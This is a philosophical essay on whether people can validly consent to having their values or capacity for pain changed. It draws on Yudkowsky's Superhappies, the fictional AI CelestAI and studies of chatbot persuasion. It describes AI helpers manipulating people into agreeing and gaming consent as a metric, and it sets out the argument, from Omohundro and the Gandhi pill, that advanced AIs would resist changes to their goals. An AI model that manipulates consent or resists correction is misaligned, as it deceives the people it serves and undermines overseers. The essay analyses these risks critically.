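Pearce's slide presentation on his website, HedWeb, uses Cameron as an example of "information-sensitive gradients of well-being". The medical evidence that she feels well is stronger than the evidence that her feelings alert her to harm. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. She felt no pain when she broke a wrist, or as the arthritis in her hip and thumb became severe. Doctors found multiple scars on her arms and hands. She also forgets words in mid-sentence, which may be related to her condition, since raising levels of the same body chemicals in mice can impair their short-term memory.

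Still, she reached her sixties before anyone diagnosed her, so a person can evidently manage with very little pain. It is unclear how many people could, because anyone with her condition who died young in an accident would never have been seen at a pain clinic.

The researchers traced her condition to two genetic differences. One is a common variant that weakens FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance made by the body. The other is a missing stretch of about 8,000 DNA letters in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood anandamide level was 70% higher than in four people tested for comparison. When Mikaeili and colleagues made the same deletion in cultured human cells, FAAH activity fell by about half. They also compared her skin cells with those of four other women and found 797 genes at least twice as active and 348 at most half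 as active. Skin cells may be a poor guide to the brain, but it looks as if she differs in the activity of far more than one gene.

The two differences may not be enough to cause her condition. Astral Codex Ten reports that an amateur analyst searched UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found a few other people with both differences, none of whom were unusually resistant to pain.

### Attempts to reproduce her condition

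The Far Out Initiative, a small company that Michael Sparks founded in 2023 after discussions with Pearce, set out to give other people Cameron's condition. It planned to deliver small rings of DNA that would temporarily silence both genes. It also wanted to breed farm animals with similar changes so they would suffer less on factory farms. That would mean making new minds to suit a bad place, though the animals would be better off than the ones they replaced.

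The Far Out Initiative abandoned that programme in its May 2026 update. The company admitted that it had no good way to get the DNA where it was needed, and that it should have taken the UK Biobank result seriously before going further. It also cited a Pfizer drug that blocks the FAAH enzyme and raised anandamide about tenfold, but gave no useful relief to people with arthritic knees. Cameron's level is less than double the normal level, so anandamide in the blood can hardly be the whole explanation. The company now thinks her brain developed differently from the start, in which case no treatment could give an adult the same mind.

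The company now plans to aim ultrasound at four brain circuits to calm constant distress while leaving people able to react to real threats. This is still only a plan, and the company was asking donors for $100,000 to keep going. Mikaeili and colleagues also hope that studying Cameron's genes will lead to new treatments for conditions such as chronic pain and anxiety, but neither project now aims at a life without pain.

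### Grief and embarrassment

Grief is harder to replace than bodily pain, because many people think it is part of love. On this view, a man who could lose his wife without sorrow never fully loved her.

Cameron's first husband killed himself, and she went back to work the day after the funeral. She told an interviewer that this sounds cold but isn't. In her view, you help someone as much as you can, and when you can't any more, you have to help everyone else. By her account she cared for him, and she seems close to her family now. If we accept that she loved him and loves her family, then love does not require grief of the usual intensity.

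There may still be something to regret about a life without pain. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller discusses evidence that most widowed people recover much faster than they expected to. He thinks they lose something by it, because when the pain goes they no longer fully appreciate how much the dead person mattered.

Pearce's scale could do that job to some extent. A widow might fall from 140 to 90 and stay there for a year. But at 90 she would still feel better at the funeral than anyone today feels at a wedding. That seems the wrong way to feel about a death, even if the feeling guides her well. The problem is more the pleasure than the absence of agony, so a designer could try to make bereavement solemn and tender without making it unbearable. People choose to see sad films and are glad they cried, which suggests that this is possible.

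Embarrassment is easier to give up. It helps people notice that they have broken a rule others care about, and a blush shows that they know it. But someone could notice the mistake and apologise without the painful feeling. The Superhappies need embarrassment even less because, as TV Tropes puts it, they essentially share their entire minds, so they have little reason to worry about what others secretly think. Guilt is harder to give up. Yudkowsky would keep the pain of knowing that you put your friend's finger in the fire, and it would be alarming to be around someone who felt pleasantly at 60 about having done that.

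### Struggle and the path of courage

Another defence of suffering is that nothing would be worth achieving without struggle. Yudkowsky approaches this argument through fiction. He says that nearly all the greatest stories are tragedies and that a story in which everything goes right is excruciating to read, and he wonders whether a life in which everything went right would be excruciating too.

He sees several ways out. Perhaps a good story needs only striving, and the pain is incidental. Perhaps the dislike of easy success is a fault in the brain that people should remove. Or perhaps tragedies have an unfair advantage because pain is more intense than pleasure. A clumsy kick can cause more pain in a second than a skilled lover can offset with hours of pleasure, and people feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. A writer limited to print will naturally use the stronger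 effect. If so, the greatness of tragedies is a result of how human nerves work and is very weak evidence about how to live.

The first suggestion fits achievement best. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that something is an achievement partly because it is difficult, meaning it takes a lot of effort. But effort need not hurt, since a chess player can work hard, badly want to win, lose, and still enjoy the whole evening. She does need a desire that the world doesn't satisfy at once, which is why Caroline found life with Prime Intellect so empty. So the argument from struggle gives us good reason to keep some frustrated desire, but little reason to keep anguish.

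Courage is an exception, because it seems to require fear. Cameron did not panic in a road accident, but it would be odd to call her brave for that. People who cannot be afraid lose the chance to be brave, though nobody creates danger just to give people that chance.

Yudkowsky quotes another worry from George Orwell, who suspected that people can only imagine happiness as relief, as when a poor family in Dickens sits down to a roast goose. If pleasure depends on contrast, a painless life might come to feel flat. Yudkowsky guesses that engineers could make every goose as delightful as the first, and that people could still want to find new dishes. That is speculation, but Cameron, at least, has stayed cheerful without needing misery for contrast.

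Yudkowsky prefers a compromise he calls the path of courage. People would still suffer broken legs and broken hearts, but nothing that grinds down and destroys a mind, and they would be stronger, so the remaining pain would frighten them less. He distrusts this preference because he has not lived both ways and may simply favour the smaller change. He also sees that the compromise may not last, since children who grew up without cancer or slavery would not think the world had already changed enough, and they might find heartbreak as intolerable as we find torture. He ends the essay undecided.

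His hesitation affects how to read the story he wrote next, because the Lady 3rd's plan to edit out pain and keep an urge to help is very close to one he had just called feasible. She also demands that humans give up heartbreak, the next step he had imagined those children taking.

### Superhappies who live well

The Superhappies travel to a nova, work out two alien languages, build better ships than humans can, and have friends, lovers and children. Their pleasures come from things that really happen to them, and they interrupt those pleasures to rescue strangers. People who dislike the idea of a painless future often picture something different, such as wireheads or Robert Nozick's experience machine, which feeds its users a pleasant false life. People living in those ways know nothing of the world, do nothing in it and have no real company.

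If knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life good, the Superhappies live well, and a critic has to find some other fault in their lives. The most likely complaint is that their tastes are thin, because they have no art that humans would enjoy and no sense of humour. That is reasonable to dislike, but it isn't obviously a result of painlessness. The Superhappies offer to acquire both and don't expect to suffer for it. A critic who thinks they are wrong about that, perhaps because values cannot be removed one at a time, needs to show what humour or art would lose without pain.

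The Superhappies are fictional, so they can show that the idea of a curious, loving, painless people makes sense, but not that humans could become one. Cameron is better evidence that humans could, though she is only one person and feels a little pain.

The Superhappies are not entirely free from suffering. The news about the Babyeaters disabled most of their crew, while the humans could still hold a meeting after hearing it. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky asks whether a speck of dust in the eye would become the new torture for someone who had never felt anything worse, and guesses that engineers could prevent it. The Superhappies do not seem to have prevented it in themselves. They have no practice at bearing distress, and humans who accepted the deal might also come to treat the ordinary hurts of the next species they met as an emergency.

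## When agreement to be changed counts

Even if a life without pain would be better, people might still have a right to turn it down. Doctors respect a modest version of this right. They usually know far more about medicine than their patients, yet a patient may refuse a treatment that every expert recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three usual conditions for valid consent: the person must have the capacity to decide, have enough information, and agree voluntarily.

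How strictly these conditions apply depends on what the person is agreeing to. A nurse can draw blood from a patient who silently holds out an arm. Doctors need fuller consent when a procedure is risky, involves disputed values, or is offered by someone with a conflict of interest and no supervisor. Changing what somebody wants requires the strictest consent.

### What the Superhappies and CelestAI obtain

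The Superhappies put their offer to a few officers on a science ship. Akon and his crew are capable adults, but they would be answering for billions of people, and a patient normally consents only to what happens to her own body. Governments do sometimes decide for everyone, as when they set a speed limit without asking each driver to agree, although traffic rules can affect more lives than any surgeon does. But drivers who dislike a speed limit can campaign against it, whereas humans altered by the Superhappies would no longer want their pain back. Akon also holds no office that entitles him to decide for humanity. His crew has no more authority in the True Ending, when it destroys a star without asking the people who live around it.

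Children, whom the Superhappies most want to help, cannot give valid consent to anything so serious. Their parents have to decide for them, and some decisions cannot wait. Deaf children, for example, ideally receive cochlear implants before age three. A permanent decision about sparing a child pain is less urgent, because the child could switch the pain on as an adult.

The Superhappies' offer does well on information because the Lady 3rd states her terms openly, including the eating of infants. It fails mainly on voluntariness. Most philosophers define coercion roughly as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or should be, unless she agrees. The Lady 3rd makes no explicit threat, but the crew can see that she will not leave humanity alone.

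Consent can be valid even when there is no good alternative. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant medical trial. Some philosophers say he cannot agree voluntarily, but by the same reasoning a rich woman could not consent to an unpleasant drug that was her only hope of survival. A better view is that consent fails when whoever makes the offer has unfairly taken away the other options. The researchers did not make the man poor, but the Superhappies would themselves be taking away the human way of life.

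CelestAI uploads only people who agree to it, and TV Tropes quotes a promise that the whole process will be "completely consensual". But Lars was drunk when he agreed, and according to TV Tropes, even a yes blurted out in anger or frustration would count. CelestAI also accepts very general permission, such as Síofra's request to emigrate, whereas bioethicists usually disapprove of letting patients agree in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best.

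CelestAI's effect on people's alternatives is harder to judge. When a village shop closes because most neighbours prefer the supermarket, the one loyal customer loses something, but it isn't clear that anyone has wronged him. CelestAI could say the same of a town whose doctor has emigrated. Unlike the neighbours, though, CelestAI can foresee the effect on those who stay, and it gains when their lives become bad enough for them to leave.

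Medical practice also treats refusal differently from agreement. If a competent patient refuses a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it, doctors still may not operate on her by force. Agreement based on a similar misunderstanding would not be enough to authorise surgery. CelestAI, by contrast, treats every refusal as temporary and acts on the first yes it hears.

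### Agreement as a target

In a story published by Strange Horizons, an AI called Allocator has safety measures that prevent it from inferring consent. It asks whether Charlie agrees to enter a simulation. Charlie supposes so, then says yeah, but Allocator patiently explains that it needs the word "Yes", which Charlie then says. The narrator remarks that nobody listens to contracts any more before agreeing to them.

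Allocator's makers presumably wanted to know that people had made up their minds, and the word was meant to be evidence of that. But a machine that gains from hearing the word has a reason to get people to say it even when they haven't decided.

Suppose a helper offers an edit to 1,000 people, 50 of whom would want it if they thought it through calmly. When the helper describes the edit plainly, 45 of those 50 agree, along with 5 of the others. The agreement rate is 5%, and nine in ten of those who agree would want the edit on reflection. The helper then learns to persuade, and all 50 agree, along with 900 of the others. The agreement rate rises to 95%, but only one in nineteen of those who agree would want the edit on reflection. The helper still edits no one without permission, but a person's permission is now almost no evidence that they would want the edit if they thought it through.

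This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistic stops being informative once somebody has a reason to raise it. Requiring stronger proof of agreement would not help much, because a helper that must get a signature and two witnesses will learn to get those too.

Persuasion can be legitimate. A doctor may raise the share of patients who accept a vaccine from 5% to 95% by explaining what the disease does. Her success depends partly on the vaccine being worth having, since she would find it much harder to talk the same people into drinking bleach. So one way to judge a persuader is to ask how well it would have done arguing for the opposite choice. If it could have got 95% of people to refuse the edit just as easily, their agreement is no evidence that the edit is good for them.

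### How well AI systems persuade

No current system can predict people as well as CelestAI does, but researchers have measured how much talking with a chatbot changes what people think and do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about fourteen minutes, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

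The next task was fundraising, which the canvassers do for a living. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It answered almost instantly, in about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A method that works about as well with false claims would often have won consent to a bad offer too.

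Giving consent is an act, and people can act without changing their opinions much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots urge people to sign one of eight real petitions, using their real names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Of eight persuasion strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. A helper that needs only a signature would therefore have a reason to leave out the explanation. Still, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, which is less worrying than if the chatbots had recruited opponents.

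Warnings do not seem to help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book to keep, without knowing that a fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot promoted them, 61.2% did. Warning people beforehand and labelling the sponsored books reduced that share only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

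A much smaller experiment comes closest to testing a persuader that argues both sides. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the wrongness of acts, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. In the main comparison, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes were still there two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The paper reports that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but a larger study that assigned the directions at random would be more convincing.

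Persuasion also depends on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers compared a Google model that had a hidden goal with one-sided information cards. The model generally did better than the cards on public policy and investment, but had mixed results on health supplements. When the researchers told it to use tricks such as guilt and fear on policy questions, 30.3% of its replies contained them, compared with 8.8% when they did not, but it did not persuade significantly more people.

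None of these systems came close to persuading 95% of the people it talked to. The participants were also paid to take part, and nobody asked them to give up anything as important as their bodies. But these were short conversations with strangers. CelestAI has years to work on each person and can arrange the rest of their life to support its argument.

### Choosing what one cannot picture

Even an honest and restrained persuader may be unable to tell people what they most need to know. The philosopher L. A. Paul opens her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) by imagining a chance to become a vampire. Vampires may say it is wonderful, but a human cannot know what being one is like, and may care about different things after becoming one. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes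 her deepest preferences.

Paul's everyday example is having a first child. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), she limits her argument to people who decide based on what they think parenthood would be like for them. To compare two futures in the usual way, they must give each a value. The value of parenthood depends largely on what it will be like for them, and they cannot know that until they are parents, so they have no value to give it. Even if they had one, they would not know whether to trust the preferences they have now or those they will have once the baby arrives.

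The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys several of her critics' replies. Some say that people can know a good deal in advance, since anyone who has looked after a much younger brother, or gone without sleep and money at graduate school, already knows something about parenthood. Others point out that we can learn how good something is without learning what it is like. If everybody who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but cannot describe it, it seems perfectly rational to look. Harman (2015) likewise argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what others say about the value of motherhood.

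Paul (2019) accepts that testimony can help people pick the happier option, but says it does not help them understand that option. She could tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, and he would still not know what green looks like. That is true, but people often choose sensibly without being able to picture the result. A dying man considering CelestAI's offer, for example, may only need to know that life as a pony is better than death.

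Changing preferences are a harder problem. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted average of the values a person holds over her whole life. Suppose the novelist whose helper could make her love sunsets is 30, expects to live to 80, and counts every year equally. She rates the sunset life at 2 during the 30 years before the edit and at 10 during the 50 years after it, for an average of 7. She rates help with the novel at 6 throughout, so she should accept the edit. If the years before the edit count double, the sunset life averages about 5.6 and she should refuse. The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer still depends on how much weight each self deserves.

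Paul's argument applies more strongly to some parts of the Superhappies' offer than to others. People know what it is like to be free of bodily pain for an afternoon, so they can at least begin to imagine a life without it, but they have much less idea what love would be like for someone who could never suffer heartbreak.

Some philosophers think a patient can validly consent to something she cannot fully understand, as long as she knows that she doesn't understand it and wants to go ahead anyway. An honest helper could meet that standard by telling the person what it cannot convey. But the person would still depend heavily on the testimony of others. Someone deciding whether to have a child can hear from parents who disagree with each other, including some who admit to regrets. In Equestria, CelestAI has already had the chance to alter every witness, and people still outside hear from them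 only through its machines.

### Approval that comes with the change

People would have much less reason to look into the mystery box if looking simply made them say they were glad they had. Sledge's contentment after the humanoids' surgery and the sunset lover's gratitude for her edit have the same problem, because the change itself produced the response.

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of approving of a knee operation if it works and a 20% chance if it fails. Her approval is then 4.5 times as likely after a success as after a failure, which makes it good evidence that the operation worked. But if an operation on her brain guarantees that she will approve of it whether or not it benefits her, both chances are 100%, and her approval is no evidence that it did.

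Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows that the problem can arise even when nobody tampers with a brain. She had to choose between working on a paper and seeing a film, and knowing that she would be glad the next day if she worked seemed a good reason to work. But the same reasoning supports both choices for parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, the child will probably grow up happy, with a character and friendships shaped by deafness, and they will love him as he is and be glad they refused. If they accept it, they will love the child who grows up hearing and be glad they accepted.

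The parents can be glad without being mistaken. Harman sets aside cases where the gladness does rest on a mistake, such as a drug that makes people harm themselves and feel pleased about it. The parents understand their child and have good reason to love him. But their love is a response to the particular child who now exists, and they could not have had that reason when he was a baby.

This difficulty also applies to policies. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend *nudges*, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, on the grounds that people end up better off by their own judgment. That test is sensible when a nudge leaves people's values alone, but when it changes their values, they judge the result partly by values the nudge produced.

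When a change is supposed to make people happy with it, their regret is more informative than their approval. If they wish they had refused, something has probably gone badly wrong. A helper that reports only how many of its clients are pleased could be hiding regret, especially if it can edit the clients who are not pleased.

In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues let people keep their book or swap it for a dollar, then told them which titles the chatbot had been promoting and let them choose again. Only about a third kept the book at first. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, learning about the promotion reduced that share by about five percentage points, so most who had wanted the book still did, perhaps because they liked it. Their continued preference is better evidence than the sunset lover's because the chatbot changed which book they picked, not how much they enjoy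 reading.

### Education and therapy

If we disregarded all approval that a change helped to produce, we would disregard people's approval of many changes that are plainly valuable. A student who spends years on Bach comes to love his music and is glad of the lessons. A patient whose therapy succeeds often values the calmer person she has become. Parents raise children to approve of roughly the upbringing they are getting, and a child has no earlier self with settled views who could have agreed to it. The Superhappies might say that they are only offering a more thorough version of what every human family already does.

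Parents and teachers, however, often fail to pass on their values. Many students finish their lessons detesting Bach, and many children reject their parents' religion. Because teaching can fail, the approval of those it wins over is worth something. A successful teacher also leaves her student better able to argue with her. The student can now play a fugue, compare it with other music and explain what she hears in it, and those abilities would help her make her case if she later decided that Bach was overrated.

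Not all education is so benign. The philosopher Jennifer Morton points out that students may enter an elite university with no wish to defend the elite and leave as members with an interest in protecting it. Their professors may give them excellent reasons at every step. Changing someone by giving them reasons is therefore a good sign, but it isn't enough to distinguish teaching from manipulation.

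Agreement to be changed can count even when no argument produced it. An antidepressant gives a patient no arguments for cheerfulness, and she may well be glad of it partly because it has cheered her up. This seldom troubles anyone, because she wanted to stop feeling wretched before she took the first pill. She had not experienced recovery then, and afterward she cannot judge the drug independently of its effect on her, but she approves both times, and each judgment makes up for some of what the other lacks. The most convincing cases have approval both before and after the change.

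Sometimes a person's earlier and later selves disagree about a change. A man may fight his family's efforts to get him off heroin and thank them ten years later. His thanks carry some weight because he probably wanted to stop even while he wanted the drug, and because nobody designed his recovery to make him grateful. If he had wanted nothing but heroin, and a surgeon had removed the craving and added the gratitude, we would have much less reason to give his thanks weight.

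### Possible safeguards

Making people wait before they agree is a simple protection, and the experiments suggest that the wait should be long. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after their political conversations with an AI, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the moral judgements in the study by Teng and colleagues showed no sign of recovering after two weeks. A long wait is little use to someone who has a month to live. The persuader would also have to stay silent during the wait, or it would have more time to persuade. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so they should be able to reread the case for and against before deciding.

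The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends leaving room to turn back from large decisions, as a couple might by living together before they marry. Volunteers in medical research also have a right to withdraw at any point. These safeguards work poorly for an edit to someone's values, because the person may no longer want to go back after the edit.

A helper could avoid this problem by giving the novelist a month of loving sunsets, automatically restoring her old values, and then asking whether she wants the edit permanently. She would answer with her original values and the memory of both lives, which would also partly answer Paul's objection. But on the last evening, the edited novelist might beg the helper not to touch her brain, and refusing brain surgery normally counts. To override her refusal, the helper would have to rely on a promise made before the edit. Philosophers disagree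 about whether people can give up the right to change their minds in this way, and the answer here may depend on whether she is still the person who promised.

Independent advice could correct a one-sided account. The adviser should gain nothing from the answer and should not have gone through the change, though someone who has would also be worth hearing. But a human adviser might be right and still lose the argument. The debaters in the experiments remained less persuasive than the AI even after eight hours with a tool built to coach them against it. People facing a much stronger persuader would probably need an equally capable machine on their side, but CelestAI destroys its rivals.

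Another option is to limit the persuader. Slowing a chatbot to human speed removed its advantage over the debaters, while labels had little effect. A ban on lying would help, but a helper that knows someone well can still mislead them by choosing which truths to tell. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish kinds of persuasion by how they work. In *rational persuasion*, the persuader is open about their aims and gives people evidence they can think over, while *manipulation* bypasses people's reasoning. By their account, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. CelestAI could argue that it had harmed no one, since millions of ponies are satisfied.

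It would be better still to remove the motive by having the helper score each edit against the person's starting values. This is more reliable than policing every conversation, but it has to be part of the helper's goal from the beginning, and outsiders may be unable to check that it is.

The remaining safeguard is a right to refuse without penalty. Researchers who want poor patients to join a risky trial can give them the life-saving drug whether or not they take part, which makes their consent much easier to trust. The Superhappies could similarly promise to leave humanity alone if it declines. CelestAI could maintain a doctor and food deliveries in every town where somebody still lives.

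CelestAI would also have to ask less often. If it asked only once every ten years, someone with a 1% chance of giving in each time would have a 95% chance of still refusing after fifty years. Even then, a man whose friends had all left for Equestria could be lonely on Earth, and CelestAI could prevent that only by turning his friends away.

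## Whether present values deserve protection

People who are free to refuse a change still have to decide whether they should. Someone who turns down the Superhappies will usually do so because the offer is wrong by her present values, which it would replace. According to a well-known argument, that is a good reason to refuse. But a slave owner would have had an equally good reason to refuse a pill that gave him a conscience, so the argument still has to explain when present values deserve protection.

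### Gandhi and the pill

*Preference stability*, a page on LessWrong, describes Yudkowsky's usual example. Someone offers Gandhi, who opposes murder, a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does, so he expects that he would commit murders if he took it. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses.

Suppose Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill, and he expects to kill three people if he takes it. If he counts each death as −1, taking the pill scores −3 and refusing scores 0. After taking it, he might score the same deaths at +3, but he makes the choice beforehand, when he doesn't care about a murderer's satisfaction.

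The argument has four premises:

1. Gandhi judges the pill by the values he has when he chooses.
2. Those values are about what happens in the world, including what happens after he has lost them.
3. He can foresee how the pill will change him and what he will then do.
4. Nothing else that the pill brings about outweighs the harm.

None of this requires Gandhi's values to be good. A paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would refuse to give up that goal for the same reason.

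*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argues that nearly any advanced system with a goal will try to protect that goal unless its designers deliberately counteract the tendency. In a talk that March, he explained that a system able to rewrite its own software could benefit greatly, because it would learn faster for the rest of its existence. But a mistake that altered its goals would also last, so he expected such a system to study itself and state its goals clearly before changing anything. He imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them, after which it would work against everything it used to want.

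Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might gain by making itself value revenge, even costly revenge, and letting its enemies see this so that they are less likely to attack. MacIntosh's *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) had already discussed situations where other people's reactions can make it rational to revise one's own preferences. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed.

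Akon's position is similar. If the Superhappies are going to remove human pain anyway, an agent determined to protect its present values will prefer the deal that at least compensates humans for the loss. Akon's inclination to accept may therefore be an attempt to save as much as he can of what humans care about.

### Whether reason requires it

Some philosophers deny that a rational machine must protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In an example from an online debate about the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second because she no longer wants a blue wall,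 so it is hard to name a moment when she acted irrationally.

A critic in the debate argues that when Marian left the button alone, she still wanted a blue wall and needed to keep that goal to get one. Southan replies that if the wall stays unfinished, that is not a failure by any goal she has at the time.

Who is right depends on what Marian wanted. Someone halfway through a jigsaw puzzle may not mind losing interest in it tomorrow, but a father who wants his children to be safe would very much mind losing interest in them, because they would still need him. Gandhi's wish is like the father's, which is why the second premise matters. Southan's side has shown that people don't have a reason to keep every goal, but they usually do have a reason to keep the goals they would resist losing.

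The first premise matters too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied mathematically whether agents that can rewrite themselves would want to. The answer depends on which values the agent uses to score the future, the same choice the novelist's helper faced. An agent that uses its present values has a reason to protect them, while an agent that scores each moment by the values it will have then does best by giving itself a goal that is trivially easy to meet. Gandhi is clearly the first kind, but most people are less consistent.

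### How people differ from Gandhi

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that humans have a single utility function. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction by giving people a huge variety of separate impulses, such as hunger, fear and affection, which often conflict.

Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, gives the mild example of a man who likes chocolate and wishes he didn't. If someone offers him a pill that removes the craving, he has one present desire that is a reason to take it and another that is a reason to refuse. Saint Augustine was in the same position on a more serious matter when, as he recalls in the *Confessions*, he prayed as a young man for chastity, "but not yet".

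The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made desires about one's own desires central to his account of what a person is. An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and Frankfurt thought the ability to form this second kind of desire distinguishes people from most animals. Yudkowsky has expressed such a desire himself, writing that he would take a pill to repair his ability to care about others if it were neurologically damaged.

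Other people want to grow without knowing exactly what they will come to want. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses students who take a music class because they suspect classical music has something in it that they can't yet hear. They are trying to acquire a value, and they would be disappointed if their tastes were the same at the end of term.

All these people still judge a change by their present outlook, as long as that outlook includes what they want to want. So Gandhi's argument allows the chocolate pill and the music class, and rules out only changes that a person would reject given their whole outlook. But a person whose outlook is full of conflicts may not judge a change the same way each time. After a heavy dinner, the man may want to lose his craving, but he may want to keep it when he walks past a chocolate shop. A helper like CelestAI could wait to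 ask until he was likely to agree.

People also lack Gandhi's foresight. *Preference stability* concedes that an agent may want to preserve its values without knowing which changes to itself would do so. A young man who joins the police to protect people may not realise how cynical the work could make him.

Even Gandhi might take the pill if enough depended on it. The LessWrong user erratio asks what Gandhi should do if only he could kill a researcher about to complete a hostile AI. If taking the pill would lead to a few murders but save billions of people, his wish to prevent deaths would count heavily in favour of it. A pacifist who cares more about not killing anyone himself would still refuse. But for someone who values results, keeping his values is mostly a means to those results, and he may have to let his values change when keeping them no longer helps.

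### One missing value

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile*, which he posted on 29 January 2009, the day before the story's first part. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, including *metamorals*, the standards people use to revise their morals. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he doesn't expect such beings to appear unless something that values them brings them about.

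He imagines minds that have every human value except one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend without caring whether any friend existed. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because it placed no value on conscious experience.

"Fragile" here means that losing one value can make a future worthless, even if the others are fully satisfied. For example, a future could be scored from 0 to 1 on variety, contact with reality and conscious experience. A future with scores of 1, 1 and 0 would be two-thirds as good as a perfect one if its overall value were the average of the scores, but worthless if it were the product. Yudkowsky thinks several human values, though not all, work more like the product. This seems right for conscious experience, since a universe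 in which nobody feels anything is hard to care about. It is more doubtful for variety, because many people would think one perfect afternoon, repeated forever, was worth something.

Yudkowsky ends by hoping for a future of conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, care about something beyond their own feelings, learn, discover and choose freely. Pain is not on this short list, which makes it harder to use his argument against the Superhappies by claiming that pain is another value whose loss would ruin everything. The Superhappies do well on most of the list, but they threaten humans' free choice.

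One reader of the story used the essay differently, arguing that the Superhappies could not remove pain and leave everything else alone. Their first attempt would make people happily insane. People without shame or guilt might become more aggressive, so the Superhappies would have to suppress aggression, which would cause further problems. Nobody knows what a sane human without suffering is like, so whenever the Superhappies were unsure how to repair the damage, they would copy their own psychology. The resulting people would think like Superhappies, with a few human values left over.

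The danger grows with the number of repairs. If each repair independently has a 90% chance of leaving the rest of the mind intact, the chance that ten repairs all do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

This is a good reason to distrust any real attempt to redesign people, but a weaker objection to the story. The Superhappies are supposed to be competent, and Jo Cameron's life suggests that a person can feel very little pain or anxiety and still be kind. The reader noticed this weakness. He complained that the proposal looks too attractive because Yudkowsky never shows it going wrong, and suggested another chapter about the consequences. Without one, readers have to judge a bargain in which humans lose pain and keep nearly everything else, and some could not see why avoiding that bargain was worth so many deaths at Huygens.

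*Value is Fragile* gives another reason for caution that applies even to competent helpers. If people lose a value completely, nobody is left who wants it back, whereas most mistakes eventually hurt someone who still objects to them.

### Mistakes in present values

If Europeans in 1600 had found a way to make their values permanent, we might still be burning heretics. They were as sure of their morals as we are of ours, and it would be surprising if we were the first generation with nothing important left to correct.

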